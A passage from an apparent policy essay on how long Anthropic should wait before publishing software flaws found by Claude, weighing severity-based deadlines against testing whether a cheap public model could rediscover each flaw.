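Severity is also an awkward basis for a deadline because people disagree about it. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who lowers a flaw from high to medium gets 15 more days. Most maintainers will judge honestly, and their ratings are often better informed than Claude's, but the rule gives an overworked maintainer a reason to choose the lower rating. Anthropic avoids the worst result by applying its seven-day deadline whenever it has credible evidence of attacks, whatever the rating.

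Shorter deadlines for severe flaws also carry a risk, because Anthropic will publish the most dangerous flaws first if maintainers miss their deadlines. It is sensible for maintainers to start work on these flaws early, but it is less clear that everyone else should learn the details early too.

Dahlman's point about the cost of discovery suggests another way to set the wait. An evaluator could give a cheap, public model the same code and see whether it finds the flaw. If it does so in a few attempts, attackers probably can too, and the maintainer needs to act within days. If only an unreleased model finds the flaw, and only after an expensive search, a longer wait is safer, at least until other developers have a comparable model. The evaluator would have to withhold any hint about where the flaw is, because AISLE's small models did well in April only after being shown the relevant code.

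Such a test would be imperfect. A failure to find the flaw might mean only that the evaluator had organised the search badly, and Niels Provos used older models to find flaws that others had missed. The result would also go out of date with each new public model, so the evaluator would have to repeat the test during a long embargo. For a laboratory that already runs thousands of searches, a few more with a cheaper model would cost little, and the maintainer would get some evidence of whether others could find the flaw with a public model, which a severity rating doesn't provide.
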